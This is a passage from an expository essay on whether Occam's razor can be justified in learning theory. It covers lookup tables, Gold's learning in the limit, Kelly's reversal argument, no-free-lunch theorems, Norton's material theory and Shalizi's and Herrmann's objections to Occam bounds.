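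The standard Bayesian answer to this is to average the predictions of all the hypotheses instead of choosing one. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, where the evidence so far makes the first value twice as probable as the second. The best single hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/3, but the best prediction is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. Choosing the hypothesis with the shortest total description therefore loses some accuracy whenever other hypotheses remain plausible.

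For the coin with 58 heads, averaging over the fair coin and the unknown bias, with equal priors, gives a prediction of 52.4%, which is better than 50% but still well short of 58%. Whether that shortfall is a mistake depends on how many coins are fair. If half of them are, and the rest have biases spread evenly from 0 to 1, then coins that land heads 58 times in a hundred will land heads on the next toss 52.4% of the time. If hardly any coins are exactly fair, the prior on the simple hypothesis was too high, and averaging carries part of that error into the prediction.

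## Simplicity and convergence to the truth in the long run

A poor prior matters less as observations accumulate. After a thousand tosses instead of a hundred, a coin with a bias of 58% would rarely be mistaken for a fair one. But on many domains, even unlimited data would not distinguish the lookup table from a method that learns, because the table's errors eventually disappear too.

### The lookup table with unlimited data

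In the 20-bit example, the table with the default answer "no" has a true error of about 25% after 1,000 observations. After ten million, its expected true error is about 0.002%, because nearly every string has appeared and the table has stored its label.

The same thing happens on infinite domains if they are *countable*, meaning that their members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as the finite strings of bits can. *Understanding Machine Learning* outlines a proof that memorising approaches the lowest possible true error on every countable domain, whatever the source. The probabilities of all the cases add up to 1, so for any small ε, some finite set of cases has a total probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose this set has n cases, each with probability at least η. The chance that any of them is still missing after m draws is at most n exp(−ηm), which shrinks to zero as m grows. Once the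 table contains all n, it can be wrong only on the other cases, whose total probability is at most ε.

For example, suppose the source produces the number 1 with probability 1/2, the number 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. The first ten numbers account for all but 1/1,024 of the probability. After 5,500 draws, the chance that any of the ten is missing from the table is below 5%, so with at least 95% probability the table's true error is at most about 0.1%.

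Noisy labels do not prevent this if the method keeps every label it has received for a case and answers with the majority. If a case is labelled "yes" 70% of the time, the majority will eventually be "yes". The method will then be wrong on that case 30% of the time, and no rule can do better.

The result fails when the source spreads its cases continuously, as with the papayas, because a new case then has zero probability of appearing in a finite table. Suppose the cases are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "yes" above 0.75 and "no" elsewhere. The table's true error is 25% whether it has a thousand observations or a trillion. A different method, which copies the label of the nearest stored number, would have a shrinking error. Rounding every number to ten decimal places would make the domain finite and restore the convergence, but the table would need about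 seven billion observations to halve its error.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that convergence in the limit is "a very weak requirement". The number of observations needed depends on the source, which the learner doesn't know. If the source draws evenly from the first billion whole numbers, a table of 5,500 observations leaves more than 99.999% of the probability uncovered. A large enough sample exists for any given source, but no single sample size is enough for every source.

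They also show that a learner can easily be made to converge. A method with a bound on its true error, such as structural risk minimisation, can be modified to keep its hypothesis if the bound is small enough and otherwise fall back on the lookup table. The modified method converges for every labelling of a countable domain, so convergence is a poor reason for preferring one method to another.

### Learning a language from examples

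In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied learning in the limit without probabilities. One of Gold's aims was to formalise how children acquire language, according to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025). A language here is any set of strings. The learner sees strings from the target language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a language. The learner *identifies* the target *in the limit* if every guess from some point on is correct.

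A memoriser guesses that the language consists of exactly the strings seen so far. If the target contains only a, aa and aaa, the guess is right once all three have appeared, and it stays right. The memoriser therefore identifies every finite language. But it fails on every infinite one, such as the language of all strings of a's, because its guess is always finite.

A learner who generalises has the opposite problem. After seeing a, aa and aaa, they might guess "any number of a's", which has a shorter description than a long list. The guess is right if the target is the infinite language, but if the target contains only those three strings, no later example will contradict the guess, so the learner will never correct it.

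Gold proved that no learner can avoid both failures. If a collection contains every finite language and even one infinite language, no method identifies all its members from examples of this kind. *The Complexity of Learning Principles and Parameters Grammars* (2012) sketches the proof. Suppose a learner does identify every finite language:

1. Show the learner the string a repeatedly. These could be examples of the language that contains only a, so the learner must eventually guess that language.
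2. Now alternate a with aa. The learner must eventually guess the language that contains just these two.
3. Add aaa, wait for the learner to guess the language of three strings, and continue in the same way.

These examples include every string of a's, so they are a valid presentation of the infinite language. But the learner keeps changing its guess forever and never settles on that language. The same steps work for any infinite language, because we can add its strings one at a time.

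In 1980, Dana Angluin determined exactly which collections of languages are learnable, as Alves (2021) recounts in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*. One necessary condition is that each language has a finite set of strings that no smaller language in the collection contains. If the collection includes every finite language, an infinite language cannot meet this condition, because any finite set of its strings is itself a smaller language in the collection.

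Much of the difficulty comes from seeing only strings that belong to the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes how examples labelled "not in the language" remove it. The learner guesses the infinite language until one of its strings appears with that label. The target must then be finite, so the learner can safely memorise. Without such labels, the absence of aaaa from a million examples is no evidence against it, since the examples can come in any order. The lookup table had an advantage because its examples were drawn at random, so a common case became less likely to be missing as more examples were drawn.

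### Fewest changes of mind

If even memorising can converge to the truth, convergence alone cannot justify Occam's razor. Solomonoff's bound has the same problem. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) writes that crediting a bias with finding the truth merely because it converges is like claiming that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

Kelly also denies that simplicity indicates the truth. A thermometer carries information about the temperature because its reading changes when the temperature does. Someone who follows Occam's razor chooses the simplest theory whether the truth is simple or complex, so the choice cannot carry such information. Kelly looks for a benefit stronger than eventual convergence but weaker than indicating the truth, and finds it in how many times a learner has to reverse an opinion before reaching the truth.

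Suppose a device emits particles at irregular intervals. It will emit only finitely many, but nobody knows how many or when the last will come. The task is to say how many there will be in total. If we follow Occam's razor, we answer with the number seen so far, so we change our answer at most once for each new particle.

If a device can emit n particles, no method that is sure to reach the truth about how many it emits can guarantee fewer than n reversals. As long as no particles appear, the learner must eventually answer "none", or the method would fail in the case where none ever come. A particle can then appear. If no more follow, the learner must eventually answer "one", and a second particle can appear after that. The same can happen with each later particle, up to the nth.

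Now consider an impatient learner who has seen two particles and answers "three", in order to avoid another reversal.

| Stage | Occam learner's answer | Impatient learner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two particles have appeared | two | three |
| A long time passes without another | two | two |
| A third appears, then a long time passes | three | three |
| Reversals from the first stage on | 1 | 2 |

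The impatient learner must eventually return to "two", because two may be the right answer. The third particle can then appear and force a second reversal. Each further particle can force one reversal on either learner, so the impatient learner's worst case always includes one extra reversal. Kelly likens this extra reversal to a U-turn by a driver who ignored directions to the motorway. The same directions are good for every driver, even though the person giving them doesn't know where anyone is going.

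The comparison concerns the worst case. If the third particle had appeared at once, the impatient learner would have been right with no reversals. Kelly also counts reversals only from the moment a learner departs from the razor, so earlier luck doesn't excuse a needless risk now.

The razor sometimes requires a learner to withhold an answer. Suppose the device emits two types of particle, and the learner can hear one rattling inside but can't tell which type it is. If the learner guesses, it may have to reverse its answer later. Waiting avoids that risk, because going from no answer to an answer does not count as a reversal.

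Simplicity here depends on how the possible answers relate to one another. "Exactly two" is simpler than "exactly three" because, if only two particles ever come, no observation will rule out a third, whereas a third particle would refute "exactly two" at once. Kelly finds the same structure in fitting curves and in searching for causes. An extra term in a polynomial may have a coefficient so small that detecting it takes arbitrarily many measurements, just as a third particle may appear arbitrarily late. In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly (2007) proves that choosing the simplest theory compatible with experience, and keeping it while it remains simplest, is necessary and sufficient for efficiency in the worst case. The measures of efficiency in that proof include the number of false answers, the number of reversals and when the reversals happen. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson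 later extended the result to learners who choose their answers partly at random.

Kelly says that the argument supports choosing among theories with different numbers of parameters, but not the inference of arbitrary computable functions, a limit that matters for the razor as computer scientists use it. The 2005 paper states this exception without explaining it, though the particle example suggests a reason. If two infinite sequences of bits differ, then whichever is correct, the observed bits will eventually refute the other, so the two are not related in the way that "exactly two" and "exactly three" are. Kelly's argument therefore seems to give no support to ranking sequences by the length of the programs that produce them, as Solomonoff did.

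### The bus timetable

In *Preferring Simplicity*, the economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) found that a learner in this kind of problem needs some ranking of hypotheses, though not necessarily one by simplicity. They imagine two commuters, Sally and Lisa, who check whether a bus runs in successive twelve-hour periods. Writing 1 when it runs and 0 when it doesn't, they observe 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Sally picks the simplest hypothesis that fits, that the bus runs in every even-numbered period, and predicts 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 again. Lisa regards every hypothesis that fits as equally good. She happens to pick the binary digits of the fraction 43/128, which begin 0101011 and continue with zeros, so she predicts that the bus will run in the next period and then never again. She could equally have picked 42/128, which has the bus never running again, or 87/256, which has it running in both of the next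 two periods.

Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The timetable is deterministic, with no random breakdowns.
- The possible timetables form a countable set, and the learner's hypotheses include all of them.
- Every finite record of observations fits at least one hypothesis.
- A learner who is indifferent between the best hypotheses is as likely to pick one that predicts 1 as one that predicts 0, whenever both kinds are available.

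Under these assumptions, Lisa's predictions are right half the time in the long run. As with the 20-bit strings, choosing among the consistent hypotheses by fit alone is no better than tossing a coin. Even if she finds the true timetable, she has no reason to keep it in the next period.

Sally's long-run success rate is 100%. Her ranking places only finitely many hypotheses ahead of the true one or level with it. Each of these either makes the same predictions as the truth for ever or makes a mistake at some point, and she then discards it. Eventually the only ones she has left are those that predict correctly.

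The proof relies on only one property of the simplicity ranking, which is that finitely many hypotheses rank ahead of or level with any given one. Someone who put 43/128 at the top of the list and the alternating timetable in thousandth place would also reach a success rate of 100%. *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011), a later version of the work, omits the bus example and calls the ranking "subjective" instead of simple. It also shows that some rankings fail. For example, if a learner always prefers whichever hypothesis has the bus running sooner and the bus never runs, infinitely many hypotheses rank ahead of the truth, and the learner waits at the stop in every period. A learner with no ranking can succeed by keeping a hypothesis until it makes a mistake, provided that each new choice gives every hypothesis that still fits the observations a fair chance.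 The model is therefore a good argument for having an inductive bias, but a weak argument for preferring simplicity in particular.

Random breakdowns make the ranking more important. If one observation in ten departs from the timetable, the true timetable will soon fail to fit some observations, while other hypotheses will have fitted them all by luck. A learner who insists on a perfect fit will keep moving from one lucky hypothesis to the next. Gilboa and Samuelson propose tolerating a rate of mistakes slightly above one in ten, favouring hypotheses that have stayed within that limit for a long time, and choosing the highest-ranked of these. The learner's success rate can then come arbitrarily close to 90%, the best anyone could achieve.

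For any learner whose choices a computer can calculate, a construction much like Putnam's produces a computable timetable that keeps the learner's success rate at 50% or below. Gilboa and Samuelson avoid this problem by considering only timetables that a computer can work out within a fixed number of steps per period.

### How long the learner may have to wait

Kelly gives an example that shows how far apart the reversals can be. A learner wants to know which of two averages, whose true values are 0.05 and 0.005, differ from zero. The learner uses the Bayesian information criterion, which resembles Akaike's but increases the penalty for each parameter as the sample grows. At about 200 observations, the method tends to favour zero for both. It switches to one non-zero value at about 30,000 observations, and to two only when the sample is in the millions. If the smaller value had been 0.0005,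 the last reversal would have taken roughly a hundred times as many observations. A learner at any of these stages cannot tell whether another reversal is coming.

Akaike's criterion would not converge to the truth on this problem. If both values are zero, each still has about a 16% chance of appearing to justify a parameter, however large the sample, so the criterion gives the right answer only about 71% of the time. Kelly does not regard this as a fault in a method designed for prediction. With limited data, an oversimplified theory may predict better than the true one, so predicting well and finding the true theory may require different methods.

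Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that people also need to rely on their current theory. Engineers use aerodynamics to decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly, and passengers' lives depend on the prediction. Knowing that a method minimises reversals gives no reason for confidence that its present answer is right. Kelly holds that learners should still commit to the simplest theory, because those who hold back may take longer to reach the truth or never reach it. That seems a fair reason to adopt a theory while research continues, but not to rely on it when deciding whether an aircraft is safe.

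Sally's method has the same weakness. If her ranking has no ties and the true timetable is in thousandth place, she will make at most 999 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates a hypothesis. But the mistakes may come at any time, since a false timetable can agree with the true one for a million periods. The counting argument limits the true error of a conjunction that fits 1,000 independent draws to 2.5%, with 95% confidence. Sally could predict the bus correctly for 1,000 periods and still have no such limit on the chance that her next prediction is wrong.

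## The sceptical view that no ranking works in every world

The counting argument derives its limit on error by assuming that one fixed source produces every case independently. A sceptic asks what justifies that assumption, or any other assumption about unobserved cases.

Hume argued that nothing justifies expecting new cases to follow past patterns. Logic alone can't justify it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the next case will break every pattern so far. Experience can't either, because the argument that reasoning from the past has worked until now, and will therefore keep working, is itself reasoning from the past.

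Occam's razor faces the same dilemma. Simple theories have often predicted well, but that record fits both the hypothesis that they predict well and the hypothesis that they predicted well only until today. Anyone who prefers the first hypothesis because it is simpler is assuming the razor in order to justify it.

The *no-free-lunch theorems* of machine learning make the logical half of Hume's argument precise.

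### Eight cases, five of them observed

Suppose each case is a string of three bits, which gives eight possible cases. The learner has seen 000, 010 and 011 labelled "no", and 100 and 111 labelled "yes". It has not seen 001, 101 or 110. These three strings can be labelled in 2^3 = 8 ways, all of which fit the sample.

Three learners now predict the missing labels:

- The *simplicity learner* picks the shortest consistent hypothesis, "yes when the first bit is on", which has one condition. It predicts "no" for 001 and "yes" for 101 and 110.
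- The *complexity learner* picks the longest. If we write each hypothesis as briefly as possible as a list of alternative conjunctions, the longest is "yes for exactly 001, 100 and 111", which takes nine conditions. It predicts "yes" for 001 and "no" for the other two.
- The lookup table predicts "no" for all three.

The table below gives the number of mistakes each learner makes under each combination.

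| Correct labels of 001, 101 and 110 | Simplicity learner | Complexity learner | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| yes, no, no | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| yes, yes, yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every possible learner averages 1.5 mistakes here. Whatever it predicts for 001, the prediction is right in four of the eight combinations and wrong in the other four, and the same is true of 101 and 110. Its mistakes over all eight combinations therefore add up to 3 × 4 = 12. Each learner makes no mistakes in one combination, one mistake in three combinations, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

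The proof holds for a domain of any size and for any sample. With u unobserved cases, every learner averages u/2 mistakes. In the 20-bit example, 1,000 distinct observations leave 1,047,576 strings unobserved. Across all possible labellings of those strings, the two-condition conjunction and the lookup table each mislabel an average of 523,788.

David Wolpert published the first results of this kind in 1992, and attributes the name "no free lunch" to Haussler. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, described the result as a law that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others.

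Wolpert (1995) applied the No Free Lunch result to cross-validation, which chooses the learning method that does best on held-back data, and "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that does worst. Over all possible labellings, each beats the other equally often. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would use anti-cross-validation, and that nobody has managed to state mathematically the assumption that makes cross-validation the better choice.

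The result depends on how one counts mistakes. If learners may state probabilities and are scored by squared error, answering 50% for every unobserved case gives an error of 1/4 per case, while definite answers give 1/2 on average. This scoring gives hedging an advantage in every domain, but it still gives no advantage to simplicity.

### A learner without a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without an inductive bias can only memorise. A cautious learner labels a string only when all the hypotheses that fit the sample agree on its label. If the learner allows all 256 hypotheses on the eight strings, those that fit the sample disagree about every unobserved string, so the learner can repeat the five observed labels but must decline to label the other three strings.

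A learner who allows only conjunctions can label all eight inputs, because just one conjunction, "yes when the first bit is on", fits the sample. The sample determines the three missing labels only because of the restriction to conjunctions, and the five observations don't support that restriction over any other.

Any one bias can also cover only a limited number of labellings. A learner that always sees the same five strings can receive only 32 different sets of labels, so it can produce at most 32 different hypotheses and be exactly right for at most 32 of the 256 possible labellings. *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, a 1989 paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, uses a similar counting argument to limit how many rules an algorithm can learn reliably. It also reports that three standard algorithms, one of them a neural network, did very poorly at learning arbitrary rules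 on three bits.

### Norton's material theory

Even if every learner needs a bias, the philosopher John Norton denies that any single bias, including Occam's preference for simplicity, can be used everywhere. On his *material theory of induction*, only background facts about the subject can justify an inference from observed cases to new ones. In his view, when scientists say that they chose the simplest hypothesis, "simplest" stands in for such facts.

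Sterkenburg lists three background facts that Norton finds in his main example, curve fitting. Someone fitting a curve needs to know how the measurements go wrong, needs a way of describing curves that gives the true ones short descriptions, and needs to try the families of curves in an order that puts the stronger or more probable processes first.

Suppose, for example, that an oceanographer has a month of water-level readings from a harbour and wants to forecast the tides. The simplest polynomial that fits the readings would give useless forecasts, because every polynomial except a constant eventually rises or falls without limit. Oceanographers instead add up waves whose periods come from the motions of the Moon and the Sun. At most harbours they would start with the lunar wave of about 12.4 hours and add weaker ones as the readings require. Choosing the shortest sum that fits is good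 advice here because astronomy supplied the waves and the order in which to add them.

Norton's account explains why scientists who all praise simplicity use such different measures of it. Its weakness is that the background facts are themselves inferred from limited observations. Astronomers inferred the Moon's future motion from its past motion, which required further background facts, and those had to be inferred in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, doubt that Norton can escape this regress. They also mention the philosopher Marc Lange, who disputes this kind of view with historical cases in which scientists generalised with very little background theory.

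### Simplicity as a goal and as a means

In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out that people in the field used the name "Occam's razor" for two different principles. The first is that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses with the same true error, because simplicity is desirable in itself. For example, a doctor can check a rule with three conditions more easily than one with three hundred. The second is that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses with the same sample error, because it probably has a lower true error. Domingos accepted the first principle, as a preference for hypotheses that people can understand, but rejected the second as unfounded in theory and unreliable in practice.

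Some of the evidence came from decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests. In 1996 the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb added branches to trees produced by a standard program. The larger trees classified every case in the sample as the originals had, so they fitted it equally well. Across a range of common data sets, the larger trees predicted new cases better on average.

Webb did not rely on the no-free-lunch theorems to explain this. In a section of the same paper titled *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, Webb inferred from Schaffer's law that the razor can be valuable only for some subset of all possible learning tasks, but accepted that real-world tasks may differ from the full set in ways that make the law inapplicable. The experiment was meant to test the razor on those real-world tasks.

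In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos argues that size might be the wrong thing to penalise, because a program that searches longer has more chances to find a hypothesis that fits by luck. The same hypothesis can therefore deserve more or less trust depending on how the program found it. Two methods that accounted for the search significantly improved the accuracy of a rule-learning program.

These results count against the claim that the smaller of two equally well-fitting hypotheses usually predicts better. They do not show, as the no-free-lunch average does, that simple and complex hypotheses predict equally well. Webb chose which branches to add by assuming that similar cases tend to have the same label, an assumption that random branches would not have reflected. On these data sets, a bias towards similarity improved on a bias towards small trees, but the trees Webb started from were built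 by a program that favours small ones.

### Simple worlds and complex worlds

*Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) examines mathematically when a preference for simplicity helps. It divides the candidate hypotheses into two classes that don't overlap, a simple class with a lower VC dimension and a complex class with a higher one. In a "simple world", a hypothesis from the simple class produces the labels, with some noise, while in a "complex world" the hypothesis comes from the complex class.

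They compare two learners. One minimises the sample error over both classes together, and the other uses structural risk minimisation, which adds a larger penalty for the complex class. For each learner they calculate a sample size large enough to ensure, with a chosen probability, that the learner picks a hypothesis from the correct class. The calculated size is smaller for the learner with the penalty in the simple world, but larger in the complex world.

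Sterkenburg accepts the general lesson but thinks they overstate it when they write that the penalty "provably slows down" learning in the complex world. They prove only upper bounds on how many observations a learner needs. A learner with a higher upper bound may still need fewer observations, and ruling this out would require lower bounds.

Recommending a preference for simplicity seems circular. If the preference has better guarantees when the truth is simple and worse ones when it is complex, anyone who recommends it appears to assume that the truth is simple.

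### What the uniform average assumes

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that their average rests on a strong assumption. Giving all eight completions equal weight means treating each missing label as a fair coin toss, whatever the sample looks like. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a 1995 response to Schaffer by R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, accepts the law but argues that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Learning is impossible in such a universe, so all learners do equally well there.

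On the 20-bit domain, a complete table of labels takes 1,048,576 bits to write out. In any language whose descriptions need no separators, fewer than one labelling in a thousand has a description ten or more bits shorter than the table. Assuming that all labellings are equally likely therefore means being more than 99.9% sure, before seeing any observations, that the labels have practically no pattern.

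Wolpert replies that he uses a uniform average to compare methods, without recommending it. He argues that we cannot choose a method just from knowing that the world is not uniform. The eight-case example supports this. If the correct labelling were certain to be "yes for exactly 001, 100 and 111", the world would be as far from uniform as possible, and the complexity learner would make no mistakes. Wolpert also proves that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of weighting the labellings.

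On this view, Bayesian arguments for the razor rest on an unstated assumption about which problems are likely, and Solomonoff's prior is an explicit one. That seems right about Solomonoff's prior, because swapping the weights of the conjunction and the table gives an equally valid bound.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the average over weightings repeats the original assumption one level up, since it treats all weightings alike. Wolpert asks users of a method to show that the true weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he has given no reason to believe that a chance process determines which learning problems the universe produces, let alone a uniform one.

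This reply refutes the claim that all learners are equally good, but a weaker theorem still holds. For every learner that works from the sample alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This result doesn't depend on averaging over situations. In the table above, for example, the simplicity learner gets all three predictions wrong when the missing labels are "yes", "no" and "no", while the complexity learner gets all three right.

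The textbook section *Limitations* offers a shorter answer to the sceptic, that because we can learn, the world cannot be random. This is convincing evidence about the world up to now, but it does not answer Hume, because it relies on past success.

### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis class

The theorems treat a learner as a fixed rule for turning samples into predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this misdescribes many standard methods, which also require the user to supply a hypothesis class. The class contains the assumptions about the problem, and the method is a general procedure for learning as well as those assumptions allow. One can then ask whether the method works well for whatever class the user supplies.

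For a finite class H and m observations, the hypothesis with the lowest sample error has an expected true error at most

sqrt(ln|H| / (2m))

above that of the best hypothesis in the class. With the 3.5 billion conjunctions and 1,000 observations, this is about 10.5 percentage points. A perverse learner who picks the hypothesis with the *highest* sample error ends up, by the same proof, within 10.5 points of the worst in the class. In the 20-bit example the best conjunction has a true error of 0% and the worst 75%. The sensible learner's expected error is therefore at most 10.5%, and the perverse learner's is at least 64.5%.

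These figures are compatible with the no-free-lunch result, which makes the two learners equal on average, because for almost all labellings no hypothesis in the class is much better than guessing. If fair coins decided the labels of all 1,048,576 strings, then with a probability above 99.99% every conjunction would have a true error between 49.6% and 50.4%. Finding the best of them would be hardly better than finding the worst. The choice of learner matters only when some hypotheses in the class are much better than others, and then the guarantee favours the sensible learner.

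Wolpert also objects that such guarantees condition on the wrong thing. They fix the correct labelling, which nobody knows, and average over possible samples, although the learner has only one sample and knows what it is. Wolpert (1996) concludes in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that a low sample error, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together make a low error on unseen cases probable.

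Suppose that coin tosses decided the labels and a conjunction happened to fit all 1,000 observations. The conjunction would still mislabel about half of the unseen strings. The counting theorem allows this, because it implies only that such a sample would almost never occur. Someone certain in advance that the labels were random would have to attribute the perfect fit to luck, but anyone with even the slightest doubt would do better to give up that belief.

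The same approach gives a defence of cross-validation. Suppose a learner can't decide between a preference for short conjunctions and a lookup table. The learner fits both on the first 500 of 1,000 observations and keeps whichever makes fewer mistakes on the other 500. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's bound puts the chosen candidate's expected true error at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the better candidate. The learner therefore doesn't need to know beforehand whether simplicity suits the problem. Choosing the candidate that makes more mistakes has no comparable guarantee.

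The guarantees still depend on independent draws from a fixed source, and they cover only finding the best hypothesis in the class the user supplied. The user still needs a reason to expect that class to contain a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this leads back to earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and soon to Hume's original problem. They think machine learning inherits that problem without making it worse.

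### Whether the defence of simplicity is circular

In a 2026 paper, Sterkenburg responds to the charge that preferring simplicity requires assuming that the world is simple. Peter Grünwald had earlier distinguished statements from strategies. "Simple hypotheses are more likely to be true" is a statement about the world and may be false. "Choose simple hypotheses while the sample is small" is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Sterkenburg argues that the strategy can be clever even for someone who doesn't believe the statement.

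On a continuous domain, for example, the lookup table minimises the sample error over all hypotheses but can fail to converge to the lowest possible true error. A suitable form of structural risk minimisation does converge to it, whether the best hypothesis is simple or complex.

For limited samples, the answer relies on the possible gain from the penalty being larger than the possible loss, a difference that Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues leave out of their conclusion. In the earlier example of 100 nested classes, the penalty could strengthen the guarantee a great deal but weaken it only slightly. A learner can accept that trade without believing that the world is simple, just as a homeowner can buy insurance without expecting the house to burn down.

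This answers the charge of circularity, but only for a modest version of Occam's razor, since the same reasoning would support any sequence of classes fixed in advance. Sterkenburg grants that the guarantees are better when the sequence matches the facts. For a particular subject, then, choosing the sequence still requires the background knowledge that Norton describes.

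## Whether simplicity or the small number of candidates does the work

The proof behind the counting argument uses the number of hypotheses in a class but not their lengths, so an equally small class of long hypotheses gets the same bound. Critics conclude that the theorem supports choosing from a small list drawn up in advance, and that choosing the simplest hypotheses is only one way to draw up that list.

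The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 1978, nine years before the theorem appeared, that learning requires only a suitable restriction of the hypothesis class and that simplicity is incidental. He wrote that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, point out that the 1987 paper deliberately built on Pearl's. They suspect that the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor were "decorative prose" and not part of the result. One of that paper's four authors described Occam algorithms in a 1992 paper as using a "small" hypothesis class and did not mention simplicity.

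### Enormous programs with a good guarantee

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), constructs a class of rules that separates simplicity from the small number of candidates. He numbers all possible rules in some fixed order and, given n observations, admits only those whose serial numbers are m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than n.

The serial number grows very quickly with m. It is 16 for m = 2, about 7.6 trillion for m = 3, and 2,185 digits long for m = 5. If the rules are programs numbered from shorter to longer, program number N is about log2 N bits long. The program for m = 7 is then 2.3 million bits long, and the one for m = 11 is nearly a trillion bits long.

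There are about n/ln n primes up to n, so the list is short. By the counting argument, the chance that any program on it with a true error of q or more fits all n observations is at most about

(n / ln n) × (1 − q)^n,

which shrinks to zero as n grows, however small q is. For n = 1,000 the exact number of primes is 168. With a 5% probability of failure, any program on the list that fits 1,000 observations has a true error of at most 0.8%. The bound for conjunctions on 20 bits was 2.5%. Yet 165 of the 168 programs are longer than the full lookup table, which takes 21,000 bits.

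Shalizi infers that the benefit comes entirely from restricting the search, not from simplicity. Someone who considers only elaborate rules gets the same benefit by sticking to one style of elaboration.

One reply is that these programs are not really complex, because a few symbols can identify them. For example, "program number 11^(11^11)" identifies a program nearly a trillion bits long. Leuenberger (2024, *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*) asked Ming Li, who co-wrote *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, about a later argument of the same kind. Li answered that if an argument favours a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces them) must be low because there are so few of them.

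This is correct for Shalizi's serial numbers, but not for every small class. Suppose that before seeing the sample, someone tosses coins to fill in 168 tables, each with a label for every 20-bit string. Each table has 1,048,576 bits, and almost certainly none has a description even 30 bits shorter. The class still has 168 members, so the bound for a table that fits is still 0.8%. Someone who has the list needs only eight bits to pick out a table, but the list itself takes 176 million bits.

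Readers debated whether the length of the set's own description matters in a discussion that cousin_it started on the forum LessWrong. Some argued that any small set gives its members short descriptions, since they can be numbered, and that describing the set adds only a fixed length, which can be ignored. cousin_it replied that a fixed length need not become negligible in a learning problem, because the sample is finite. That seems right. The theorem only requires each hypothesis to have a short name within a list drawn up beforehand, and every small list provides such names, however long the list's own description is.

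Another reader asked why any rule in a sparse random set should fit the observations. For the 168 random tables and 1,000 distinct strings, the chance that at least one fits is less than one in 10^298. The guarantee is valid, but the learner will almost certainly have no fitting table to apply it to. A small class is useful only if it contains a good hypothesis, and we can't tell from its size whether it does.

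### Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" theorem

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann makes this objection formal in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). He proves a very similar result to the 1987 theorem, but one that would justify preferring complex hypotheses on the same interpretation. An Occam algorithm in effect restricts the learner to the C shortest hypotheses, for some number C, while Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm restricts it to the C longest hypotheses for strings of a given length. The proof depends only on C, so both algorithms need the same number of observations. Because the two theorems would then recommend opposite preferences, Herrmann concludes that the 1987 theorem does not support Occam's razor.

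The conjunctions on 20 bits show both the strength of this argument and the difficulty with it. We measure a conjunction's complexity by its number of conditions. There are 801 conjunctions with at most two conditions, and 1,000 observations give this class a bound of 1.0%. Any set of 801 conjunctions with all 20 conditions gets the same bound. But each of those conjunctions is true of only one string, and the sample contains about 250 "yes" strings, so it refutes all of them.

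Herrmann's theorem therefore needs a further assumption. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, Herrmann says that learning requires both a restricted hypothesis class and a guarantee that the output will be approximately correct. The guarantee depends on what Herrmann calls a similarity property. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis explain it, some of the hypotheses that survive the restriction must be similar enough to the truth to fit the sample, even if the truth itself is not among them. Herrmann argues that Occam algorithms also rely on this property, because a learner who doesn't know the true rule can't know that it is short. On this view, the guarantee depends mostly on this unstated assumption.

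The full set of conjunctions lacks the property, as the example shows, but a small class of long hypotheses that contains a near copy of the truth is easy to construct. One such class consists of the 801 short conjunctions, each altered to reverse its labels on the same 100 strings, picked at random beforehand. Listing these exceptions adds about 1,500 bits to every rule. The altered version of the true rule mislabels 0.01% of all strings and has a 91% chance of fitting all 1,000 observations. A learner restricted to these long rules would usually predict about as well as one restricted to the short ones.

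### Starting short and lengthening

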